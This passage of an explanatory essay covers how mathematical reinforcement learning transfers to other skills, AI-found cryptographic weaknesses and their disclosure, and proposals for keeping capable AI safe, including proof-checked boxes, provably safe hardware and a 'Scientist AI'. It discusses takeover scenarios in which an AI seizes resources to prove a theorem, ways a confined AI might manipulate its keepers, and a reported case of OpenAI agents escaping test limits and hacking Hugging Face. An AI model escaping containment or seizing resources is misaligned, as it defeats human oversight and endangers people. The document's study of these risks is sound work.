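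The copy trained by reinforcement learning improved from 60.4% to 87.8% on a set of competition problems. It also improved from 42.6% to 57.7% on graduate-level science questions and from 29.7% to 40.6% on programming, although it had not been trained on either. A copy that imitated solutions did nearly as well at mathematics but fell from 69.2% to 42.3% at following instructions. It seems to have learned the style of a mathematical solution and used it on tasks where that style was inappropriate.

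The team also calculated an index of transfer, which divides a model's average proportional gain on other tests by its average proportional gain in mathematics. For other kinds of reasoning, the index was about 80%, but nearly all of that comes from one planning test, on which the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Recalculating the index from the published scores without that test gives about 15%.

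The later paper *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the planning result. It used the same base model and mathematics problems collected by Huan's team. Its trained model scored almost the same as Huan's on the planning test, 66.1%, but the untrained model had already scored 54.3%. The two teams' scores for the untrained model probably differ so much because they ran the test differently. An untrained model can often work out the answer but does not give it in the expected form.

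Cheng's team also gave the same mathematical training to Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that developers had already trained to follow instructions. These are some of the scores before and after:

| What the test measures | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Programming | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
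| Graduate-level science | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| Responding safely to harmful requests | 74.0 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

In science, planning and tool use, one model improved while Gemma got worse. Gemma had gained only two points in mathematics, so there was little improvement to transfer. Both models became worse at following instructions and at dealing safely with harmful requests, although Gemma's losses were small. A company would normally correct this with further training, but it suggests that problem-solving ability can spread to new tasks without making a model better behaved.

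Cheng's team explain the mixed results by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. Suppose a model would approach a new question with algebra 20% of the time, by checking cases 30%, and by analogy 50%. Mathematical training rewards algebra and checking cases but never analogy. In the team's simplified theory, analogy disappears and the other two keep their proportions, so the model now uses algebra 40% of the time and checks cases 60%. It then succeeds twice as often as before if the question needs algebra, but always fails if it needs analogy.

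Real training is less drastic, but the team saw a similar effect. They had Qwen attempt 240 questions 16 times each, both before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About one in eight of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the untrained model's 16 attempts at that question, so the training did more than remove options.

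A loss of strategies could matter for discovery, because the systems that solved famous problems made thousands of attempts. On the 2024 AIME, training roughly doubled Qwen's chance of solving a problem on the first try. But with 1,024 tries at each problem, the trained model solved 83% of the problems and the untrained one solved 90%. On the 2025 AIME, the trained model did better both on the first try and with 1,024 tries.

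Other experiments suggest that training on other subjects improves a model's mathematics more than training on mathematics improves its other abilities. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained a smaller model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Each raised its mathematics score by 18 to 26 points. Training on mathematics raised its science score by only 9 points, from 10.7% to 19.6%. Guessing on the four-option science questions would score 25%, so part of that gain may just be the model learning to state an answer properly. The order of training also mattered. Training on mathematics after science lowered the science score from 38.3% to 25.4%, while a model trained on mathematics first reached 40.8%.

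Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a model further on only logic puzzles. The share of hard Olympiad-style problems it could solve within 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. The model had already seen plenty of mathematics in its original training text, and it probably learned from the puzzles to use that knowledge step by step and check its work. This is evidence that general habits of reasoning exist, but Wang and the AI companies are more interested in whether getting better at mathematics improves other abilities, which this experiment didn't test.

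The habits that carry over from mathematical training may be quite specific. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares ways of using reference material to teach a model mathematics. Models given preselected material did worse than the untrained model on a test of finding information by searching. A model that had to find its own material did slightly better than the untrained model, by 1.7 points, apparently because the habit of looking things up carried over.

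Two further studies of small models found modest effects outside mathematics. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics left general reasoning and coding scores the same or slightly higher. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) describes the gains as limited.

These models are all much smaller than the ones that make discoveries, and their training was short. Companies train their largest models on many subjects at once, so the damage seen in these experiments is mostly avoidable. The evidence so far suggests that training on mathematics somewhat improves nearby skills such as programming, but there is little sign that mathematics alone produces a broadly capable model.

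### General models and work without clear tests

The strongest evidence that mathematics and other abilities go together is that general models overtook specialised systems at the Olympiad and went on to produce the largest results of 2026. Scores on different tests also tend to rise together as models improve, so Epoch AI can usefully combine many of them into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

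This pattern cannot show that mathematical ability causes the other abilities. Each new generation of models has more computing power, more data and better training in everything, so scores would rise together even if no skill helped another. The pattern does support treating mathematical ability as a sign of other abilities. If the same improvements raise most abilities at once, a model that proves the Riemann hypothesis is probably much better than its predecessors at other things.

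It is harder to tell how much better models are at work that has no clear test. Claude Fable 5.2, released in the same month as the Riemann proof, scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which grades code on whether a project's maintainers would accept it. Maintainers care whether code is readable and fits the rest of the program, as well as whether it runs. The score was the best in Anthropic's comparison, and low scores are expected because the test was designed to be hard for current models. Still, a model can write working code that falls short of what experienced programmers want, much as Claude's proofs pass Lean's checks but exasperate mathematicians.

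Scores like this also come from models that the public can use, and the companies have stronger ones they have not released. OpenAI's internal models, for example, solved open combinatorics problems that the released GPT-6 Astra had failed to solve. The companies rarely publish how their internal models perform on tasks where success is hard to test, so outsiders may be comparing one model's mathematical ability with another model's weaknesses.

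### What would settle the question

A company with one of the strongest models could repeat the experiment that Huan and Cheng ran on small models. It would give two copies the same amount of extra training, one on mathematics alone and the other on a mixture of subjects. Experts who did not know which copy was which would judge their work on tasks chosen beforehand, such as planning a laboratory study or advising on a difficult legal case. If the copy trained on mathematics did as well as the other, its skill at proofs would be carrying over to other kinds of work. If it improved only at mathematics and programming, companies could no longer justify their heavy emphasis on mathematics by its general usefulness.

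Yudkowsky's argument is about repeating the method, so it needs a different test. The most telling result would be an AI model that improved the training of other models more than a company's own researchers could with the same computing budget, and whose improvements still worked at full scale.

Wang's argument implies a rough timetable. By his account, about two years passed between o3's success at school competitions and the point where AI had nearly mastered coding. If the gap after the Riemann proof is similar, AI should be outperforming the best people in most fields by the end of 2028. If experts still prefer human work then in subjects without clear tests, either raw intelligence, at least the kind that proves theorems, was not the main thing missing, or the remaining obstacles were much larger than he thought.

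## Can a mathematical discovery itself be dangerous?

Yudkowsky and Wang worry about what a model that is good at mathematics could do in other fields. In cryptography, a mathematical discovery can be enough to cause harm. Much of the encryption that protects banking, messages and software updates is secure only because nobody knows a fast way to solve certain mathematical problems. Finding a fast way to solve one would weaken every system that relies on that problem. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

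### Why encryption depends on unsolved problems

*Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) explains that the padlock in a web browser means two devices have set up a connection using very hard mathematical puzzles. RSA's puzzle is to split a number into its two primes, as in the earlier example of 33 = 3 × 11. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 takes a minute by hand. Someone who has only 8,633 and tries dividing it by each prime in order, starting with 2, 3 and 5, succeeds on the 24th attempt. A common size of RSA key has 617 digits, and the same search could take more than 10^300 attempts. Faster methods exist, but no published one could split a number that size on an ordinary computer in any useful time.

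Elliptic-curve cryptography, which many websites and cryptocurrencies use, relies on a different puzzle about points on a curve. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve both puzzles quickly. Nobody has built one that large, but the US standards agency, NIST, has already chosen post-quantum standards to replace these systems.

The two main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The underlying problem is like solving equations whose answers are slightly wrong. Suppose two secret whole numbers satisfy 2*x* + *y* = 11 and *x* + 3*y* = 18. Doubling the second equation and subtracting the first gives 5*y* = 25, so *y* is 5 and *x* is 3. If the 11 is off by one and reads 12, the same steps give *y* = 4.8. Rounding 4.8 to 5 corrects the error here, but with hundreds of unknowns, the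 errors grow at each step until they hide the answer.

Shor's method exploits a hidden repetition in the older puzzles. Nobody has found an equivalent weakness in the lattice puzzle, but nobody has proved that it is hard either. In September, Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret, rests on shaky assumptions that AI might overturn.

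### July: two attacks on weaker targets

On 20 July, researchers from Anthropic and four universities released CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks that measure how well AI models can break encryption schemes. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five models each broke 65% to 86% of the easier schemes, and 6 to 12 of the full-strength schemes in a harder group. In *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), Bruce Schneier called these early results, but "definitely something to watch".

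Eight days later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported two attacks found with an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a method of signing digital files that NIST was considering as a post-quantum standard. The other was a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. AES scrambles data in at least ten rounds, and cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge its safety margin. Neither result affected any system in use.

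The two results were announced together, but Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptographer's blog, judged them to be very different in quality. According to The Hacker News, two researchers needed nearly a month to be confident that one of the attacks was correct.

The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) classed the work as an AI hazard, partly because AI and future quantum computers together might break Bitcoin's cryptography. That reason is weak because Bitcoin does not use HAWK. Still, an intergovernmental organisation now lists mathematical results in a catalogue of AI risks.

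### October: an old suspicion laid to rest

Claude's next cryptographic discovery increased confidence in an existing standard. ECDSA, a signature method that the US adopted in 2000, uses curves that depend on numbers called seeds. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, supplied the seeds without explanation. Some cryptographers suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness only it knew about. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) notes that they had good reason, because the NSA had given a different standard a backdoor, or secret way in.

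According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the seeds were "just timestamps". An ordinary random number generator had produced them from a computer's clock, which makes a backdoor much less likely. Anthropic published the answer and told readers they did not need to do anything.

### November: rumours and four papers

On 25 November Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that he was virtually certain AI companies were withholding major cryptographic discoveries. Rumours spread that AI had cracked RSA. Mowshowitz, who compiled a timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks much of the early talk misread Aaronson and that, as far as outsiders know, nobody had "cracked" anything.

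Even the title of a paper was hard to keep secret. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, said he knew about unpublished work at Anthropic and posted a scrambled version of the title. By the next morning, others had unscrambled it.

That evening, 30 November, Anthropic released four papers about lattices. One contained a quantum algorithm that, for keys much larger than anyone uses, in theory solves some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA faster than earlier methods. At real key sizes it is far slower. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in "structured" lattices, which use repeating patterns to keep keys small, and that the other three papers raised its confidence in lattices without such patterns.

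More than 20 outside cryptographers, who had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group that weekend, agreed that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards. Knodel (2026) concluded in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a mathematical breakthrough is not necessarily a cryptographic break. The mathematician Elliot Glazer blamed the weeks of secrecy for needless panic. He was right that these papers posed no immediate danger, but the companies had made other discoveries they had not published.

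### December: weaknesses in systems people use

On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The NSA separately urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography.

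The NSA also told them to remove several unapproved methods, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies commonly use. This list does not show what the companies had found. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*, note that the agency did not say anyone had broken or weakened those methods. The NSA left the lattice standards unchanged and suggested larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

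In their joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had separately found the weaknesses in recent months. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so a software update cannot fix them. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

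Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). He too saw no immediate threat. The Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, the version with 617-digit keys (cited in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

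VandeHei (2026) gives a more worrying account in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. He writes that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that Google has made similar progress, though less of it. He does not name his sources, and the companies have not said this publicly.

### Changing the locks

People can protect themselves by switching to the post-quantum standards, but some have made much more progress than others. According to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*, Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, says that 73% of the human traffic reaching its network already has post-quantum encryption. Bitcoin and Ethereum still rely on elliptic curves. Even an honestly chosen curve can become obsolete, and Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December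 that they would move away from P-256, one of the curves whose seeds Claude had just explained.

OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. An executive order from June gives US agencies until 2030 and 2031 to protect their most important systems, and until 2035 to finish. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports that British guidance also sets 2035 as the deadline for large organisations. The timetables are long partly because some devices check the signatures on their software with code that nobody can update, so their owners have to replace the devices.

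Switching to new encryption does not protect messages someone has already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later. If someone copies a hospital's encrypted records in 2026 and a usable attack appears in 2032, those records are exposed even if the hospital changed its encryption in 2027.

The new standards could also turn out to have flaws. The review group therefore recommends hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. It also recommends designing systems so that their owners can replace a scheme quickly.

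### Should the companies have stopped?

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's summary, the agency wanted any further work done by a small team that coordinated closely with it. Neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed the request when Faisal wrote. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, and says it is unclear whether every company agreed. The joint statement did not mention a request, but AFP inferred from it that the companies were still running tests, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

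The companies argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research "will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". They cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for her work on the foundations of cryptography. In her article, Goldwasser (2026), *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, she supports caution about disclosing discoveries and closer coordination between AI companies and security agencies, but opposes slowing discovery itself. She argues that cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open research and attempts to break it, and that nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, as Fortune discloses beside the article.

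Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which supports her view that others could do the same. The warning of 2 December was also possible only because somebody had looked for weaknesses. However, the reported request came after the companies had made their discoveries and the government had been warned. Further work could make a hard-to-use weakness easy to use, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal it. Restricting that work to a small team is closer to the caution Goldwasser accepts than to a halt in research.

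Her argument also supports the companies' conduct less than they imply by citing it. She values open scrutiny, but outside cryptographers can't examine or build on secret research. The NSA is also an imperfect supervisor, because it collects foreign intelligence and could benefit from a weakness that nobody else knows about. It has hidden a backdoor before, though in this case it has publicly urged people to adopt encryption that the weaknesses don't affect.

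If the companies' rivals are years behind, a pause could give people time to switch before anyone develops a usable attack, but if they are only months behind, it would mostly stop defenders from learning what to expect. Nobody has published evidence that settles how far behind they are.

### When a theorem becomes a security incident

A correct theorem can be dangerous if it makes systems that people depend on easier to break. Verifying the proof in Lean doesn't settle who should see it or when. A researcher who finds a bug in a program can tell its maker privately and publish once it is fixed. A flaw in the mathematics of a cipher affects every maker that uses it, and the fix may take a decade. Two companies and a few officials are now deciding how much everyone else should know during that time. This is a matter of public policy because it affects banks, hospitals and dissidents who have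 no part in the decision.

Secrecy is also harder for mathematics than for weapons. The Algorithmic Bridge notes that Soviet spies got details of the American atomic bomb before its first test, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to build one. A mathematical method may be usable almost as soon as it is known. The blog suggests withholding the models that can find such methods, though its claim that no human could ever find them is too strong.

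Theorems this dangerous are probably rare outside cryptography. A theorem can cause harm directly only if it provides a method that works on available equipment, against something that people can't quickly change. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not do this, because knowing how primes are distributed doesn't reveal the factors of a particular number. Even a proof that P equals NP might be harmless. If the method needed *n*^100 steps, a problem of size 10 would take 10^100 steps, far more than any computer could perform. In biology or weapons research, people would still need materials, laboratories and time to use a new theorem.

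AI research is the most plausible exception. A much cheaper way to train models could be a short piece of mathematics that any company with enough chips, including the least careful, could use within weeks. Training consists largely of multiplying matrices, so OpenAI's new method for multiplying them would be an example if it were faster in practice.

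## Could an AI that only does mathematics be kept safe?

A theorem can do harm only if somebody uses it. An older worry is that a very capable AI might do terrible things to find one. The best-known example, more than twenty years old, is about the Riemann hypothesis.

### The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, credit Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, with suggesting that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. The program could harm people without being hostile to them, because they would be living on the materials it needed.

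Yudkowsky discussed a larger version in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), where the AI turns the whole solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to do as much computing as possible, and kills everyone along the way. He thought two kinds of mistake could lead to this. In one, an AI with decent goals might not look far enough ahead to notice that its plan would kill its users. He considered this easy to prevent, since even a crude check on how many grams of matter a plan would affect could prompt the AI to think harder about the consequences.

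The other mistake is to make the proof the AI's only ultimate goal. Someone who asks for a proof also wants to be alive to read it, but the AI's goal would not include that. Yudkowsky thought that only "sheer gibbering stupidity" would lead anyone to do this. He also expected many harmless mistakes in the laboratory first, so "we won't be blindsided".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same example in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) to illustrate "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI puts nearly all available resources into the means of reaching its goal. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to that chapter, explains that even an AI asked to make just ten paperclips can have this effect, because it can always become slightly more certain that there are really ten. Similarly, suppose Lean accepts a proof and the AI is 99.9999% sure that the checker has no bug. Covering a continent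 with extra checkers might raise that to 99.99999%. The gain is less than one in a million, but an AI that cares about nothing else would still pursue it.

The guide also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who objects that "being smart is not the same as wanting something" and that the urge to dominate comes from natural selection. He is right that intelligence alone does not produce such an urge. But Bostrom's argument only assumes an AI with a goal that has no limits, and people could give it one by accident.

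Most of what the story assumes was missing when Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Levent Alpöge was directing Claude, and the proof was not its only goal, because Anthropic trains it to help people with many kinds of work and to refuse harmful requests. The story is right that more computing power helps with hard problems, as OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes showed, but the Riemann proof needed only existing computers. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Claude tried to obtain more of them, although Alpöge has not released the logs that would settle this. AI companies already give their models enormous computing power to beat their rivals, so a model has little need to seize it.

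Yudkowsky was right to expect warnings. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

Understanding AI connects Bostrom's scenario with the hypothesis's status as a symbol of dangerous AI, and Yudkowsky now calls the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary". But Bostrom's scenario is about an AI with a badly chosen goal, while the canary is about how capable AI has become. Claude's proof is good evidence of capability, but it is little evidence of how a more capable model would behave if its goals were wrong.

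### A prover that can only answer yes or no

If the danger comes from what an AI does in the world, one solution is to build an AI that can only do mathematics. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that interacts only with a proof checker and can only add to a library of proved statements. Its developers would train it only on mathematics and computer science, so it would know little about the outside world and would never learn to hold a conversation. That would give it few opportunities to seek power. People would not have to trust it either, because a program of a few hundred lines can check its proofs.

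Yudkowsky explored an extreme version of this idea in an imagined conversation between Alice, who wants an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who doubts that it would be safe. Alice puts the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon, and Bob worries that it could manipulate the radio signals. She then hides it inside layers of simulation and limits its answers to a few bits. Bob replies that if people ask which of two policies is better, even a one-word answer could steer them towards disaster.

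Finally, Alice restricts the AI to proving theorems that people have chosen in advance, using Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual axioms of mathematics. A checker outputs 1 if a proof is valid and 0 if not, and thermite then destroys the equipment. Bob agrees that this might work. Unless the checker has a bug, the AI cannot make it output 1 for a false theorem. The AI could still withhold a proof, so people would learn nothing reliable from a 0.

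But Bob considers this system useless for protecting the world from other, more dangerous AI, which matters most to him. When Alice suggests asking it about the Riemann hypothesis, he asks how that would save the world. Bob speaks for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded to work on the safety of advanced AI. Its researchers rarely knew exactly which theorem they wanted to prove, so he estimates that Alice's box would have advanced some fields of mathematics by decades but the institute's own field by only a week or a month. An AI that could also suggest theorems would be more useful, but it could propose an AI design with a hidden flaw.

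Bob's standard is very high, and many mathematicians would want the box for the mathematics alone. He is more convincing when he argues that it is hard to know what to ask, and AI has made the least progress there. The box also would not stop people from misusing a theorem. If it confirmed that a fast way to break a cipher exists, attackers would know it was worth searching for, and if its owners published the proof, the proof might contain the method.

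The strongest provers of 2026, such as Claude and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, are unconfined general models that learned mathematics along with many other subjects, including psychology and computer security. A company could put a general model behind a yes-or-no checker, but safety would depend entirely on that barrier, because the model would already know a great deal about the people outside it. A company could instead train a model on mathematics alone, but the prover might be weaker, because training on other subjects seems to help with mathematics.

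### Using proofs to control other machines

There is a possible answer to Bob's complaint that the theorems would not help with safety. People could ask for proofs that other machines will behave safely. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that this is the only path to advanced AI that people can be sure of controlling, because even a superintelligent system "cannot prove a mathematical falsehood". They propose three steps:

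1. AI discovers useful knowledge and algorithms.
2. AI turns them into ordinary software that carries a proof that it obeys certain rules.
3. Powerful hardware refuses to run any software without such a proof.

Suppose terrorists ask an AI to design a virus. Under this scheme, the design software would have to prove that its product was harmless, and a DNA synthesis machine would not make anything without a separate proof. Nobody would need to know whether the AI was well intentioned. Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect the finished software to contain neural networks, whose inner workings are too messy to verify easily.

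Some computer scientists have argued that containing a superintelligence is impossible because no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it will ever do something forbidden. For any harmless calculation, one can write a program that runs it and launches a missile if it ever finishes. Deciding whether that program is dangerous requires knowing whether the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every calculation. Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme avoids the problem because the hardware only has to check a proof of safety supplied with each program. It refuses any program without a valid proof, including some that are safe.

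In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the hardest parts were writing the software and proving that it met its specification. Their example of success was seL4, the core of an operating system, which people had proved correct with "gargantuan effort". AI has since become far better at both tasks. Proofs about large programs differ from proofs in number theory, but after Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem there is much less reason to think that the amount of work is the main obstacle. They also wanted humans, with AI's help, to keep control of the specification, which remains difficult. The scheme would also need every maker of powerful chips to adopt the same rules, which they have not done.

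### What a proof leaves out

Dalrymple and his co-authors divide the problem into three parts. A world model describes mathematically what the AI's actions will cause, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the model.

Household robots are one of their examples. A simple one might move at 2 metres per second, notice people 1 metre ahead and then brake. In the world model, braking slows it by 4 metres per second every second, and people stand still. The specification is that it must never touch a person. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, which is 4 ÷ 8, or half a metre. The robot therefore always stops in time in this model, and Lean would accept the proof.

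Suppose the floor has just been mopped, and the brakes slow the robot by only 1.5 metres per second every second. The robot needs 1.33 metres to stop, so it hits the person. The proof is still correct, but the model did not include wet floors. The designers could allow for any braking rate from 1 to 4 metres per second every second, which would limit the robot's speed to about 1.4 metres per second. That guarantee would cover the wet floor, but it would still fail if someone walked towards the robot.

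The specification can also be wrong. A rule that a robot must never touch a person would still let it knock a bookcase onto someone. Forbidding all harm would cover the bookcase, but it requires formal definitions of harm and of causing harm, which Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge are not easy to give in general. Defining harm is even harder for a chatbot, because whether its advice is harmful can depend on almost any fact about the person who follows it. Designers often use a substitute that is easier to measure, but one that works well in ordinary situations may fail once a powerful AI is trying to satisfy it.

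Attackers have already exploited gaps like these, breaking into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in hardware that the proofs had assumed would work properly. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that it is easy to specify that nobody can use a computer without valid credentials. A system could meet that specification even if its password were easy to guess. They also report that, for 15 years, the code that was supposed to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000.

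One way to handle an imperfect model is to include its errors in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the guaranteed probability is 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000 steps. The formula is useful if someone can estimate ε, but that estimate comes from experience rather than proof and is least reliable in situations nobody has thought of.

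### Is a good enough model possible?

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible. He argues that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories, and that any design simple enough to prove safe would probably need an impossible amount of computing power. The paper adds that guarantees are impossible for adaptive systems in unpredictable environments.

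The objection about physics is easier to answer. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are extremely accurate in the conditions where AI operates, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. But they admit that a perfect theory of physics would not be enough, since whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells.

To the objection that the world is too complicated to model, they reply that an AI could only carry out an elaborate plan to take control if the world were predictable enough for planning, in which case an accurate model must be possible. This is a good answer to the claim that no such model can exist, but it does not show that people could build one they understand, or do so before someone builds the dangerous AI. They also argue that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that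 a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is probably their best reply, because it holds even when the model is poor.

People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and his co-authors suggest listing everything a person might do, without predicting which they will choose, and proving that the AI is safe in every case. But if people might jump in front of the household robot at any moment, it can never move fast enough to be useful without breaking the rule against touching them. A rule that the robot must not be moving when it touches someone would be more practical, but finding such rules takes judgement.

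Recent research suggests that a good model is still some way off. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents a "vision" of world models that AI could both learn and formally analyse, although it cites early work that measures how far a simplified model departs from reality. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions alone do not show that a model is safe. An accurate model can still lead to harm if its sensor data are misleading or the system that acts on its predictions makes a mistake.

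### An AI that predicts but does not act

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed building a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions without goals of its own. Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to work on it.

A Scientist AI would consider many theories and weight each one by how well it explained the evidence. Suppose one theory about a new drug is 90% likely and predicts no harm, while another is 10% likely and predicts that the drug will harm half the people who take it. A system that used only the more likely theory would classify the drug as safe. A Scientist AI would combine both theories and estimate the risk to each patient at 5%. If people had set a limit of 1%, it would advise against the drug. It could also check the plans of other AI systems and block those that were too risky.

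There are far too many possible theories to calculate these probabilities exactly. Bengio's earlier work, which Dalrymple and colleagues describe, uses a neural network trained to approximate them, and the approximation should improve with more computing power. But it can still be badly wrong about a rare disaster, the case that matters most.

Anyone could turn such a system into something close to an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. Bob's worry about Alice's AI therefore applies here, and more strongly, because a Scientist AI would give detailed answers on any subject. Its advantage is that it would have no reason to mislead people if its training worked as intended. But superhuman mathematics came from training that rewards a model for reaching a result, so developers would have to show that a system trained mainly to estimate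 probabilities could compete.

### Britain's test of the idea

The best-funded attempt to put some of these ideas into practice is probably Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) designed by David Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. According to Ammann's revised plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, the original 2024 version aimed to show that the most advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields.

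The programme had planned to pay a dedicated team to develop the machine learning it needed, but dropped the plan shortly before applications closed. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained why. The last four or five leading models had improved so quickly that Dalrymple expected companies to develop much of what was needed anyway. He thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose no team. The theorem-proving results of 2026 suggest that he was right about the companies.

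Dalrymple was much less hopeful about the rest of the problem. In January 2026 he said that the science needed to make sure advanced AI is reliable was "just not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure", according to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*. He thought the next best thing was to control AI systems and limit the damage they do.

Nora Ammann has since taken over the programme, and ARIA expects its first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are correct. The projects range from protecting the code on millions of Android devices to containing AI agents.

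These are sensible places to start, because engineers can describe a computer chip far more completely than a household, and some security rules are easy to state. If the work on containing agents succeeds, people will have stronger evidence that an AI cannot escape its enclosure, but they will still have to decide which of its answers to act on.

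## What is lost if a proof is correct but nobody understands it?

A proof checker such as Lean lets people rely on a result without following the reasoning behind it. That is useful when the theorem is about whether a robot will stop in time, but in pure mathematics, many people want the reasoning more than the result. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that for most of history, convincing people that a theorem was true also meant explaining why it was true, because only someone who followed a proof could check it. With Lean, people can be convinced that a theorem is true long before anyone can explain why.

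### A field that emptied

William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982, argued in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that the job of mathematicians is "finding ways for people to understand and think about mathematics". He drew on his early work on foliations, which divide a space into layers, like the skins of an onion. He quickly proved a string of what he called dramatic theorems, but he was much less successful at communicating the ideas behind them, and other mathematicians left the field. He had assumed that people wanted answers, but he learned that "more than the knowledge, people want personal understanding".

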